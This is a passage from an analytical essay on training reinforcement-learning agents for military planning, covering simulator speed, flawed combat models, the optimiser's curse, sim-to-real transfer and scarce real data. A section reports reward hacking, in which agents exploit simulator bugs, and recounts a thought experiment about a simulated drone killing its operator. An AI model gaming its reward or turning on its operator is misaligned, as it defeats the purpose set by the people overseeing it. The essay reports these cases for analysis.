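The hope was that a shared interface for military simulators would encourage research as one had for Atari games, where it led to hundreds of papers. The general-purpose toolkits available in 2020 were unsuitable. OpenAI Gym, the most popular, did not support multiplayer games, and its copy function worked only for Atari games.

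Developers have since built parts of what the survey recommended. Black and Darken use Atlatl with Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, so that researchers can plug in standard learning algorithms. Atlatl can run without a display with AI on both sides, or let a person play through a web browser. Its combat model is simple and leaves out chance, which makes experiments quick. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023) describes another system with a Gymnasium interface. LEAD can also exchange data with other companies' military simulators through the protocols that link simulators in joint exercises. It is meant to replace hand-written computer pilots, which trainees find predictable. Such a connection lets an agent act in an existing simulator, but it does not by itself make the simulator faster or let a program copy a battle.

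In late 2025, the US Air Force was still looking for a common platform for digital wargaming. It asked companies for ideas for a cloud-based "integration hub" with modular interfaces that would work with, or similarly to, its approved simulation tools (DefenseScoop, 2025). The request also covered language models that could turn a chosen course of action into formatted orders. Because this was a request for information, it is evidence of what the Air Force wanted, not of a working system.

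### Training in the Pentagon's own simulator

One of the approved tools in that request was the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration, and Modeling (AFSIM), a standard combat simulation in the US Department of Defense. In the RAND study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) had already connected AFSIM to open-source learning software. Their work is direct evidence that an RL agent can practise in a simulator the military uses for its own analysis.

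The agents planned highly simplified missions in which a strike aircraft had to deal with a surface-to-air missile site, with help from a jammer or a decoy. They learned to have the strike aircraft take advantage of the jammer's or decoy's effect on the site, without scripted rules for cooperating.

Training was inefficient, however, and the agents sometimes lost what they had learned. This *learning collapse* can happen when one update changes the neural network too much. If the policy gets worse, the agent plays poor practice games and has little good play to learn from. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that also trained OpenAI Five, reduces the risk by limiting how much each update can change the policy. A collapse wastes the runs that led up to it, which is a much greater loss when the simulator is slow.

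Zhang and colleagues expected computation to remain a significant challenge. They could not say how much more time and computing power a realistic mission would need, with dozens of aircraft against dozens of missile sites. Examples from real missions could not replace simulated ones, because air forces have flown very few missions against air defences and nearly all of those succeeded.

Air missions are also comparatively easy to simulate. RAND's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* attributes the interest in RL for mission planning partly to the relative simplicity of the simulated environment. A simulator of an aircraft crossing enemy airspace does not have to model concealment in woods or queues at bridges, so it has less to compute than a simulator of a brigade crossing a river.

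### Learning the simulator itself

If a simulator is too slow or too difficult to copy, a neural network can learn to predict what the simulator would do, as in MuZero. MuZero's network turns the current position into a list of numbers, and from that list and a possible move it predicts the next list. It also predicts the reward, the most promising moves and the likely final result. Copying a list of numbers takes very little computation, so a program can search in the learned model as if it had a copyable simulator.

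The network can leave out some details of the game, such as the texture of a wall in an Atari game. In the river crossing, it might track the strength of the force at the bridge and ignore the exact position of a lorry 20 km behind the front.

In the earlier example with one-second simulations, ordinary search runs the simulator 800 times for each decision. A program like MuZero would search using its network's predictions and run the simulator only once, to carry out the chosen order. If each prediction took a millisecond, the decision would take about two seconds instead of more than 13 minutes.

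Even an agent that plans with a learned model, as MuZero does, has to train that model on battles in the original simulator, so a slow simulator still limits how much it can learn. Each prediction also builds on the one before, so small errors can grow as the program looks further ahead. MuZero was also expensive, at an estimated $288,000. Its successes were in board games and Atari games, which do not hide enemy forces from the player.

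*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a military project, uses a learned model for a narrower purpose. Language models write a plan, and a simulator tests it against an opponent. The opponent uses the learned model to predict where the planning side's most important units will go, and it moves its defences and assigns its weapons accordingly. Errors about high-value units count for more in training, so the model learns to predict those units best.

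This opponent raised the average suppression rate, which measures how strongly the defence hampers the plan, by 31.8% compared with a traditional rule-based test. The result suggests that a learned model can make a simulated enemy more demanding, but it does not show that such a model can replace a combat simulation. Huang and colleagues still use a conventional simulator to compute movement, weapon ranges, hits and damage, and they still count the number of simulator runs that RL needs among its main drawbacks.

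### Giving up detail for speed

The more direct solution is a simpler simulator. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to balance speed against accuracy. In the two Dstl scenarios, training and testing together ran at around 86 steps a second in *Command: Modern Operations* and nearly 700 a second in RET, an open-source simulator written to run headless. The scenarios differed, so the eightfold gap only roughly indicates how much speed a simpler simulator could add.

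Robotics researchers have written physics simulators that run entirely on graphics chips and can simulate thousands of robots at once. Combat is harder to speed up this way because graphics chips work best when they do the same calculation for every item, and at any moment one unit may be driving, another searching with radar and a third surrendering.

Developers can also use both kinds of simulator. An agent could learn the basics in 100,000 fast battles and then fight 1,000 more in a detailed simulator. At an hour each, those 1,000 battles would take three machines two weeks. Black and Darken plan a similar progression, from Atlatl to a more detailed combat simulation, but had not reached the second stage in 2024.

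Training in the detailed simulator may then undo some of what the agent learned in the simple one. RET does not model fuel, so an agent could win all 100,000 fast battles with a flanking march that would leave real tanks stranded halfway. A thousand detailed battles would expose the mistake only if the detailed simulator tracked fuel.

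## What happens when the combat model is wrong?

A combat model only estimates how war works, whereas a Go program can apply the exact rules of the game. When simulated tanks attack a bridge, the software needs estimates of how often a tank gun hits at 1,500 metres and how soon a shaken platoon recovers, as well as someone's judgement of whether the defenders will stay and fight. An agent trains on these estimates as if they were rules, so it learns their errors too.

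*Validation* means checking how well a model's results match the real thing it represents for its intended use, so a model can pass for one use and fail for another. Goodman and colleagues consider *Command* and *Flashpoint Campaigns* accurate enough to help an umpire judge possible combat outcomes in a larger wargame, or to show whether a branch of a plan deserves more attention. An umpire can overrule a ridiculous result, but a training program keeps it and rewards the agent if the result is in the agent's favour.

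### Sixty survivors or none

One of the oldest combat models shows how much can depend on a single figure. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described a battle in which every unit can aim at any enemy unit. Let B and R be the numbers of Blue and Red units. Each Blue unit destroys β Red units an hour, and each Red unit destroys ρ Blue units an hour:

dB/dt = −ρR  and  dR/dt = −βB

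βB² − ρR² therefore stays the same throughout the battle, which is why this is called the square law. If 100 Blue units meet 80 equally effective Red units, the difference between the squares is 100² − 80² = 3,600, so Blue has √3,600 = 60 units left when Red has none. If Red is more effective, perhaps because it has dug in, its 80² = 6,400 is multiplied by its effectiveness relative to Blue's. Blue loses if Red is more than 10,000 / 6,400 ≈ 1.56 times as effective.

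| Red's effectiveness relative to Blue's | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 60 Blue |
| 1.3 | 41 Blue |
| 1.5 | 20 Blue |
| 1.6 | 12 Red |
| 2.0 | 37 Red |

An agent that trains with the figure 1.0 learns to attack whenever Blue outnumbers Red. If the real figure is 1.6, Blue should attack only with at least 1.27 times Red's numbers, and the agent will lose every battle it starts with a smaller advantage. It could not have learned this in training, where it won all of those battles.

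The choice of law matters as well as the figures. Under Lanchester's linear law, which suits hand-to-hand fighting and unaimed artillery fire, 100 Blue units against 80 equally effective Red units end with 20 survivors, and Blue loses if Red is more than 1.25 times as effective. Historical data do not always settle which law to use. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews attempts to fit the laws to the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. The square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data, a logarithmic version for 94% and the linear law for 90%. The basic laws failed to fit the battle of Kursk in 1943, even when analysts divided it into phases or gave different weights to different forces. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes such mismatches to factors including weather, misjudgement, breakdowns and luck.

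Even the close fit at Iwo Jima is weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts normally estimate β and ρ from the battle they are fitting. A staff planning an attack needs those values beforehand.

A simulator could get every local fight right and still get the campaign wrong by moving the reserves too slowly. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rules in Ground Combat*, assumed that the square law held in every small fight and asked whether a similar law would hold one level up. The answer depended on how long information, decisions, manoeuvre and a breakthrough battle each took.

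### What the official reviews found

GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, has examined these models since at least 1980, when its report *Models, Data, and War* stressed the difference between models based on scientific fact and those based on judgement expressed in numbers. GAO (1987) then assessed three simulations the Army had used to judge air-defence weapons, scoring each on 14 factors. The main weakness in all three was that there was little evidence anyone had compared their results with operational tests, historical data or other models. One could not simulate a battle long or large enough to assess a gun meant to protect a whole division. GAO did not claim that the three simulations represented every Pentagon model.

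Davis and Blumenthal, both experienced modellers, argued in *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991) that many military combat models were inadequate and that the Pentagon seldom evaluated them well. Their examples include officers learning false lessons from simulated war. Some large wargames averaged the terrain within each map hex, so officers wrongly learned that certain regions were impassable. Officers also learned that an offensive fails without a big numerical advantage, because the models understated the effects of surprise, fast manoeuvre and flank attacks. The officers could at least compare these lessons with their training and experience, whereas an agent trained only in the simulator has no outside experience to compare them with.

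More detail does not necessarily make a combat model better. Davis and Blumenthal complained that sponsors favoured detailed models even though every added detail brought in more uncertain figures, and that these models could produce loss rates far higher than any in history. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could hold its front, estimates from different studies ran from 15 to 45. In late 1990, as the US considered an offensive to retake Kuwait, most of the models analysts were using dealt almost entirely with defence.

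Davis and Blumenthal thought good analysts could partly make up for a flawed model because they knew its limits and worked around them. They worried most about people who used a model as a black box, and a learning agent is the extreme case of such a user.

After The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) revived the criticism, Alt, Morey and Larimer published an article in the military operations research magazine *Phalanx* that was partly a rebuttal, according to the institute. GAO's *Defense Strategy* (2019) found that the armed services generally did not test the key assumptions in their analyses of what forces they needed. In February 2022, the Deputy Secretary of Defense changed the rules, telling the services to offer several options, highlight their main assumptions and test how results change when a new technology performs better or worse than expected. This should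 make the uncertainty in their studies clearer, but it does not make the underlying simulators more accurate.

More recent evidence comes mainly from weapons testing. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report*, from the Pentagon's independent test office, notes that the US missile defence system still lacks an adequate, accredited set of models, which was also among the system's top five challenges the year before. Models matter here because safety, security, cost and logistics limit live tests. According to GAO (2026), the Secretary of Defense ordered the office in May 2025 to cut staff and drop functions that the law did not require. Its civilian workforce fell from 126 positions, 106 of them filled, to 30, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office does not validate campaign models, but with less oversight of weapons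 tests, modellers may get less reliable data on how weapons perform.

A war can also show how inaccurate a wargame's assumptions were. *Revisiting RAND's Russia Wargames After the Invasion of Ukraine* (Gentile, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) compares the assumptions in RAND's earlier games about a Russian attack on the Baltic states with what happened in Ukraine. It concludes that designers should explain clearly why they made each assumption and how much it matters. Those explanations help a human audience, but an agent trained in the same scenario still learns to act as if the assumptions were true.

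### Why optimising makes the error worse

An error in the combat model that does little harm when a staff compares three plans can do much more harm when a computer compares thousands. Suppose that 1,000 plans each have a true 50% chance of success. The model's estimate for each plan is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 40% and 60%, but a few are off by 30 points or more. The program picks the plan with the highest estimate, which on average is about 82%, although that plan's true chance of success is still 50%.

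The best of 10 such plans would appear to succeed about 65% of the time, the best of 100 about 75%, and the best of a million about 99%. The real success rate is 50% in every case. Decision analysts call this overestimate the *optimiser's curse*. Running the same simulator more times reduces the effect of luck within the simulated battles, but the 10-point error comes from the model itself, so the winning plan will score 82% again.

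Searching can still be worthwhile when some plans really are better than others. If the plans' true chances of success also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-looking of 1,000 plans appears to have about a 96% chance of success but really has about a 73% chance. That is far better than an average plan, but a commander who believes the 96% figure may take a risk that a 73% chance would not justify.

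This example also treats the errors as independent. If the simulator overrates all Blue tanks by the same amount, the program will favour plans with more tanks, even though no single estimate looks like an outlier. Reinforcement learning is especially prone to exploiting such errors because it keeps adjusting its plan in whatever direction raises the score, rather than choosing from a fixed list. The score doesn't distinguish a better tactic from an error that has the same effect.

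### Tricks that work only in the simulator

Sometimes an agent finds a flaw that a person would immediately recognise as a bug. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*. The cause may be a badly chosen reward, but in the cases below it was mostly an error in the simulated world.

In the 1990s, Robert Feldt, a Swedish software engineer, used an evolutionary algorithm to write programs that control a cable system for stopping landing aircraft. Some of the programs got nearly perfect scores by applying a force that would have wrecked a real aircraft but was so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero.

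Programs can also exploit the rules of wargames. In 1981, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a science-fiction wargame about naval battles in space. Most human players built balanced fleets, but Eurisko's fleet of many slow, heavily armoured ships with small weapons won. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat won again with a fleet that could destroy its own damaged ships to keep up its average speed. Both victories were fair because the rules defined the game, but a navy that used the same rules as a model of war would have bought a fleet suited to the game rather than to real combat.

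In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek simulation, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it over the hiders' walls. This was possible because the physics engine let an agent push itself along without touching the floor. The researchers had not expected it, although they had written the environment themselves.

One famous military example comes from a simulation that was never run. In 2023, US Air Force Colonel Tucker Hamilton described a simulated drone that killed its operator because the operator kept denying it points. He later explained that this was a thought experiment.

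Subtle errors in a combat model are more dangerous than obvious ones. A staff officer who sees a tank drive through a mountain will reject the plan, but an attack that succeeds because the simulator makes defenders retreat slightly too early looks like good tactics.

### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

Air combat is the best-known case in which agents of this kind moved from a military simulation to real equipment. In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s in one-on-one, guns-only duels. The open-source software JSBSim computed how the aircraft moved. An agent scored damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a range of 500 to 3,000 feet.

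Heron Systems, a small American company, trained its agent with reinforcement learning. The agent won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, flew in the simulator with a virtual-reality headset.

Critics at the time pointed out that the agent often won by flying almost straight at its opponent and firing accurately just before the two aircraft passed each other. Air Force training rules prohibit head-on gun attacks because the aircraft may collide, so pilots don't practise them. The agent also received the exact position and motion of the other aircraft at every moment. A pilot has to keep the opponent in sight while turning at several times the force of gravity, and can lose it in the sun or behind the cockpit frame.

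The head-on attack was partly realistic, because a real gun can hit an approaching aircraft. But the simulation made the shot easier than it would be in the air, and an agent that collided lost only the round. The 5–0 result was good evidence that the agent could fly and aim in that simulator, but much weaker evidence that it could beat the same pilot in real flight.

DARPA then moved to the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that can take its flight commands from experimental software. In December 2022, agents from the programme flew it for more than 17 hours against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA reported no major problems but acknowledged some differences from the simulation results. By September 2023, the programme had completed 21 flights, and engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The X-62A then flew against an F-16 with a human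 pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

Two safety pilots on board could have switched the agent off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. It also said the agents followed the safety rules for human pilots, so the unrestrained head-on attacks of 2020 did not carry over unchanged. DARPA did not announce who won.

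The ability to manoeuvre a fighter close to another aircraft therefore transferred from simulation to real flight, though only after a lot of engineering. The flights involved no live weapons, so they did not test the simulator's estimate of whether a shot would hit or what damage it would do. They also did not show that an agent could find a hidden enemy using its own sensors. In mid-2025, Sweden's Saab and Germany's Helsing tested an agent on a Gripen E fighter in practice combat beyond visual range, including against another real Gripen. These flights were closer to modern air combat, but the shots were still simulated.

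### Why an aircraft is easier to check than a campaign

A flight model mostly describes physics that engineers can measure. They can test a wing in a wind tunnel, fly the same turn ten times in an afternoon and compare each flight with the prediction. If the real aircraft turns 3% more slowly than the simulated one, they can correct the model by the next flight. Combat modelers cannot fight the same campaign ten times, and records of past campaigns are sparse.

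Errors are also easier to correct in control than in planning. A flying agent observes the aircraft many times a second, so if it rolls too far, it can recover almost at once, and such corrections often cancel small errors in the flight model. A brigade that sends its reserve to the wrong crossing may need half a day to bring it back, and a small error in the estimate of Red's effectiveness can change the decision about whether to attack at all.

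Even models of physical systems can be hard to validate, however. Models of a missile interceptor need data on enemy missiles, decoys and jamming that the US cannot simply measure. This is part of the reason for the Pentagon test office's concern about the tools for assessing new interceptors, which Sherman (2025) reports in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding*. Validation is hardest for the parts of a battle that depend on what the enemy has and what people decide to do.

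### Training against several wrong models

If no single combat model is right, an agent can train in many different ones. *Domain randomisation* does this by changing the simulator's uncertain values between practice runs, so that the agent cannot rely on any one value. The method has worked in robotics. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation, varying friction, object size and other properties. The real hand then solved a Rubik's Cube, though it succeeded in only about 20% of attempts on the hardest scrambles.

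In the Lanchester battle, the program could draw Red's effectiveness at random between 0.7 and 1.8 times Blue's. With 100 Blue units against 80 Red, Blue would win 78% of the practice battles. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, attacking earns 0.57 on average, so the agent still learns to attack. It now attacks only when it has more than 1.12 times Red's numbers, whereas before it needed only a bare majority. But if Red's real effectiveness is 1.6 times Blue's, Blue still loses. Randomisation prepares an agent for the range and weighting its designers chose, and a real value of 2.0 would fall outside that range.

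An agent with memory can do better. It might notice that it is losing units faster than expected in the first hour, conclude that Red is stronger than usual, and withdraw. This works only if the plan leaves it a way to withdraw.

Randomisation also cannot add what the simulator leaves out. RET, Dstl's fast simulator, does not model fuel, so an agent trained in it would learn nothing about running out, however much its parameters were varied.

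A *model ensemble* is a set of simulators with different designs, and the program prefers plans that do well in all of them. With Red 1.3 times as effective, Blue's attack succeeds with 41 survivors under the square law but narrowly fails under the linear law. An agent that had to succeed under both would not attack. With enough pessimistic models, almost every attack fails in at least one, so such an agent might almost never attack.

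Averaging the models also reduces the optimiser's curse. If four models make independent errors of 10 points, the error in their average is 5 points, and the best-looking of the 1,000 equal plans appears to succeed about 66% of the time instead of 82%. Combat models often share data and assumptions, so their errors are rarely independent. If half of the variance in the errors is common to all four, the figure is about 76%. If all four leave out surprise, their agreement is no evidence of how a plan would fare against it.

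The third safeguard is to keep one simulator out of training and use it only to test the finished plan. If its errors are unrelated to the training simulator's, the plan that scored 82% will on average score 50%, and the staff will discover the mistake. If developers retrain the agent until it passes, however, they are optimising against the second simulator too, and the test is no longer independent.

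Testing plans against a stronger opponent, such as the learned one that Huang and colleagues use, does not replace testing them in a second simulator. The planner and the opponent fight in the same simulator, which determines every hit and loss. If the simulator overstates a missile's effectiveness, a plan that depends on that missile looks better than it is, however strong the opponent. Huang and colleagues warn that policies trained by RL are often closely tied to their training environment and may generalise poorly when weapon parameters or equipment change.

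### A squad in a replica village

The US Army's AGAMOTTO project faces these problems on a much smaller scale. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from West Point that would let the leader of a small unit test a plan, or ask for a better one, in the few hours before a mission. The prototype copies positions and routes from the Army's mapping software into RIDE, a military simulator built on the Unity game engine. The test took place in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. One squad of about ten soldiers had to destroy another, using small arms.

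RIDE ran at 50 times normal speed on a single gaming computer. The basic version of the agent finished training in 3.8 hours, within Corbett's six-hour limit. Its rewards had leveled off, but it killed no enemy soldiers. Corbett then tried four variations, and only one killed any, averaging one per battle.

Corbett's explanation is that the agents settled on a behaviour that was better than its close alternatives but far from the best. The rewards may have caused this. Moving closer to the enemy earned 0.002 points per decision, so an agent could collect up to 10 points over a battle of 5,000 decisions, twice the 5 points for destroying the enemy squad. The three variants with the highest average rewards, between 7.75 and 8.66, killed nobody, while the one that did make kills averaged 2.04.

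Even a successful agent would have learned a simplified fight. In the current version, soldiers cannot enter buildings or call for artillery. They move in fixed formations, and the squad cannot send a few soldiers ahead to scout. These omissions could change which plan is best in a village. An agent might learn to cross an open square because its soldiers cannot take cover in the houses, or to hold a street that a real enemy would shell.

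Corbett raises the sim-to-real gap mainly to criticize earlier work that trained agents on images from the simulator's screen, and he presents RIDE's terrain and combat physics as a way to narrow the gap. He acknowledges that the missing features can alter outcomes and make the results shallow, but still considers the simulator useful for estimating movement times, engagement ranges and possible casualties. These estimates are easier to check than a whole plan. For example, a squad can time itself walking the route. All the results so far come from RIDE, and a planned study with real leaders has not yet been done.

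## How much real data is there to learn from?

An agent can learn from records of real operations and exercises by imitating the decisions people made, as AlphaStar did with human games before it began playing against itself. Analysts can also use the records to correct the simulator an agent trains in, by comparing its results with real outcomes such as how many tanks each side lost. Imitation needs more detailed records, because an agent copying a brigade staff needs to know what the staff knew at each moment and what it ordered, while analysts correcting a simulator mainly need records of the forces, the conditions and the result.

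### What human games did for AlphaStar

StarCraft II can save every order in a game as a replay. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human players from a public, anonymised collection of 971,000 replays. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "Elite" opponent from 87% to 96%.

The researchers also tested how much the human games mattered, using one map, one of the three races and shortened training. They scored each version on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of winning of about ten to one, and gave a program that never acts a score of 0.

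| How the agent used human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation first, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for straying from human-like play | 1,400 |
| As above, with rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human games scored lower than StarCraft II's easiest built-in opponent, which scored 418. Goodman and colleagues wrote that RL alone could play the game at a high level, though not at Grandmaster level. This test does not support their claim, although longer training might have helped.

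Trial and error can steer an agent away from good strategies because they do badly at first. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse when it starts building aircraft, because it uses them badly, so it learns to avoid them. Human games give it examples of aircraft working. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to an agent that started by imitating human play. Keeping the agent close to human play throughout training added another 380.

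AlphaZero needed no human games because, unlike AlphaStar, it could search ahead using exact rules. OpenAI Five also learned without recorded games, but people who knew Dota 2 designed its reward, which gave points for much more than winning.

A feint pays off only if many other orders are right, so an agent that tries it clumsily will learn to avoid it. AlphaStar faced the same kind of problem in StarCraft II, but it could learn from replays of human games. Military planning has no comparable collection, and it also lacks the exact rules that let AlphaZero learn without examples. If 100 brigade staffs each recorded ten complete exercises a year, they would need 971 years to match AlphaStar's 971,000 replays.

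### Battles and exercises

The US Army's CDB90, one of the best-known databases of past battles, covers about 660 battles from 1600 to 1982 and is publicly available. It lists each side's strength and losses, the terrain, the weather and the winner, along with historians' judgements of factors such as surprise and leadership. Analysts can use it to check whether a simulator's loss rates are plausible, but it does not contain commanders' orders or what they knew when they gave them, so an agent cannot use it to learn to imitate their decisions.

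Data on individual weapons can be scarce too. Lockheed Martin's *Operational Impacts of Training Technologies* (2024) suggests studying records of roe deer shot by hunters because it finds so little objective data on lethality. Lockheed Martin sells training systems that could collect better data, so it has an interest in emphasizing the shortage.

Instrumented exercises record far more than battle databases do. Soldiers fire lasers instead of bullets, and sensors on people and vehicles register the hits. Armies wanted these systems partly because their older measures of unit performance relied largely on judgement, according to *An Application of Tactical Engagement Simulation for Unit Proficiency Measurement* (1979).

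The UK may have an unusually long record of this kind. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities and Risks for Defence & Wargaming*, Tom Mouat, a wargaming specialist at the UK's Defence Academy, claims that the Ministry of Defence paid to keep all the data from the Saab part of its Tactical Engagement System for the past 30 years. The data include positions, movement, shots, hits, timings and weather.

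Other sources support parts of this claim. The laser system entered service in 1994, according to Ebbutt's *Saab marks 30 years of British Army training support*. A version for overseas exercises tracks individual soldiers and vehicles and gathers data for the review after the exercise, according to Shephard Media's *UK extends Saab DTES contract*. Neither source shows that anyone kept the data, so Mouat's claim is the only evidence here for a 30-year archive. Saab also kept changing the system, so any older records may be in different formats.

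Army Technology quotes a Saab manager as saying that the company had supported up to seven exercises a year since 2009. At that rate, a complete archive covering 30 years would hold about 210 exercises. It might include millions of shots, enough to estimate how often soldiers hit a moving target at 200 metres, but it would include only about 210 examples of how to plan an exercise.

The lasers also distort the fighting. A hedge that would not stop a bullet can stop a laser, and nobody under laser fire expects to die. Mouat's slides list no orders or reasons among the recorded data. He follows his claim with a warning that an AI cannot detect when its data are bad. The ministry also has good reason to restrict access, because the records would show an enemy how British units move and where they are vulnerable.

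Virtual exercises are easier to record. In Exercise Urban Warrior 5, about 190 soldiers fought several scenarios in a simulation at Warminster, and the organisers recorded their actions for Dstl to analyse, according to Shephard Media's *British Army conducts largest ever virtual exercise*. These records can show how soldiers make decisions, but the simulator still determines who gets hit.

### Wargames

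Wargames are the closest match to planning, because officers make the decisions a staff would make. But organisers run each one only a few times, and the report on a game may explain its turning points but leave out what each player knew at each decision.

Some players also behave in ways an agent should not copy. Goodman and colleagues mention the "last turn effect", in which players who know the game is about to end gamble everything on winning, even if this would expose a real force to the enemy's next move. An agent trained on those records would learn to do the same.

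In March 2025, speakers at ITEC, a military training conference, proposed building an archive of past wargames that AI tools could search for insights while people plan, run and analyse new ones (ITEC, *Applying artificial intelligence techniques to improve wargaming design and delivery*, 2025). The Hoover Institution in California already has an online wargaming archive, which includes the 1979 report on laser exercises. Reports like that one are useful to people, but an agent needs the situations and orders in sequence. Sponsors also classify many games, which makes it hard to combine records from different countries.

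### What Ukraine has recorded

Ukraine has by far the largest known collection of data from a current war. The main source is DELTA, its battle-management system, which combines reports and video from the front. Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI on this material, has 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. A detection system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry says the system finds 70% of enemy targets in real time, but does not explain how it counted the targets the system missed.

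Access to combat data has widened quickly. In March 2026, Ukraine announced that allies could train drone software on its data from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The UK signed an access agreement in August, and in September it invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the data, which Ukraine anonymises and releases after a delay to protect its soldiers. The data are free, but companies must license the resulting software to the Ukrainian army, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Fakti's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*.

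This is a great deal of data for teaching a drone to recognise a tank, but much less for teaching an agent to plan. A frame shows where a tank was, but not why it was there, what its commander believed, or which other plans the staff had rejected. The archive also includes audio and text, according to Fakti, and Ukraine has systematically logged combat statistics, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Such material could help analysts estimate losses or reconstruct some decisions, but the uses that Ukraine and the UK describe are mostly detection and guidance. One British pilot project uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect military bases, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*.

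The data also go out of date. CEPA's *Ukraine's World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business* points out that Russian crews fit their tanks with cages and improvised armour, so software trained on older images may not recognise them. Ukraine keeps adding new images for this reason. Records of tactics probably go out of date too, because a route that was safe before drones became common may now be deadly.

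### Why imitation fails away from its examples

An agent that copies good staffs might make a mistake in only 1% of the situations they recorded, but one mistake can put it in a situation that none of them recorded. If it sends the bridging engineers too late, for example, the first company may be stranded on the far bank. Good staffs rarely let this happen, so the records contain few examples of how to recover.

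In the worst case, every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. An agent that makes 10 decisions then makes 0.53 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if it recovered immediately after each mistake. With 20 decisions the average is about 2, and with 100 it is about 37. Doubling the length of a short plan nearly quadruples the expected number of mistakes.

*DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation", is a training method that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011 to address this problem. The agent first learns from records of an expert's play and then plays for itself. The expert marks what to do in each situation the agent reached, including ones the expert would never have got into. The developers add these answers to the records, retrain the agent and repeat. If the expert could usually recover from a single mistake, the expected number of mistakes grows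 roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, instead of with its square.

The expert's time becomes the main limit. If an officer needs one minute per decision, correcting 1,000 games of 20 decisions takes about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The method also assumes that the expert knows the right answer. Mouat describes an exercise in which 40 senior officers planned a humanitarian operation in Somalia. Their solutions varied widely, and he thought this made them much better. If different officers correct the same agent, it may learn a compromise that none of them would choose, such as splitting the force equally between the bridge and the upstream crossing.

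Synthetic data can reduce the amount of human play needed. *Synthetically Generating Human-like Data for Sequential Decision Making Tasks* (2023) addresses the difficulty of collecting human play: volunteers are hard to find, need training and may still produce poor data. The method combines a reward that encourages human-like behaviour with DAgger to generate new examples of play in a computer game. The generated play completed the game's tasks every time, and adding imitation learning made it more like human play. Synthetic data can fill gaps between recorded examples, but it cannot show how people would act in a kind of battle that nobody has recorded.

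### Why one war counts as only a few cases

Five million frames are not five million independent pieces of evidence. If they came from 50,000 flights, there would be 100 per flight, and many of those would show the same tank seconds apart. Statisticians allow for this with an *effective sample size*. For k groups of m related observations,

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the observations in a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Here the group is a whole war. For a question such as what a tank looks like in snow, ρ may be tiny. If it is 0.00001, 5 million frames from one war are worth about 98,000 independent ones. But if the question is whether surprise can break a prepared defence, every observation shares the same two armies, the same leaders and much of the same terrain. If ρ is 0.1, the 5 million frames are worth only about 10 independent cases, and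 recording ten times as many would still leave about 10.

There are few wars to learn from. The Correlates of War project, a standard academic dataset, counts 95 wars between states from 1816 to 2007, most of them fought before armies had guided missiles. If a type of campaign succeeded in three of five comparable wars, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. Analysts can get more cases by dividing a war into battles. This works well for questions about platoons but less well for questions about national reserves or alliances.

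### When little real data is enough

Some researchers think agents can do without most of this data. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) argues for training command-and-control software on data from simulation and wargame runs, which it considers affordable. Search algorithms need no training records. Dstl's air agent and the dogfighting agents learned their tactics in simulation.

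People can also supply knowledge in a more compact form than records. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) says that planning generally requires human intuition and rules of thumb early in the process to limit the search. Five scripts written by officers can partly replace the kind of human replays that AlphaStar learned from, although the agent is then confined to those scripts.

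These replies are convincing for narrow tactical tasks, where a simulator needs only a few measurable quantities. For the river crossing, engineers can time 30 raft trips on an exercise. If the times have a standard deviation of four minutes, the average is accurate to within about a minute and a half, which is good enough for a simulator in which an agent practises scheduling rafts. But timing more raft trips would not help the staff predict whether the battalion on the far bank will fight or withdraw when the first company lands.

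## How do fog of war and deception differ from hidden information in games?

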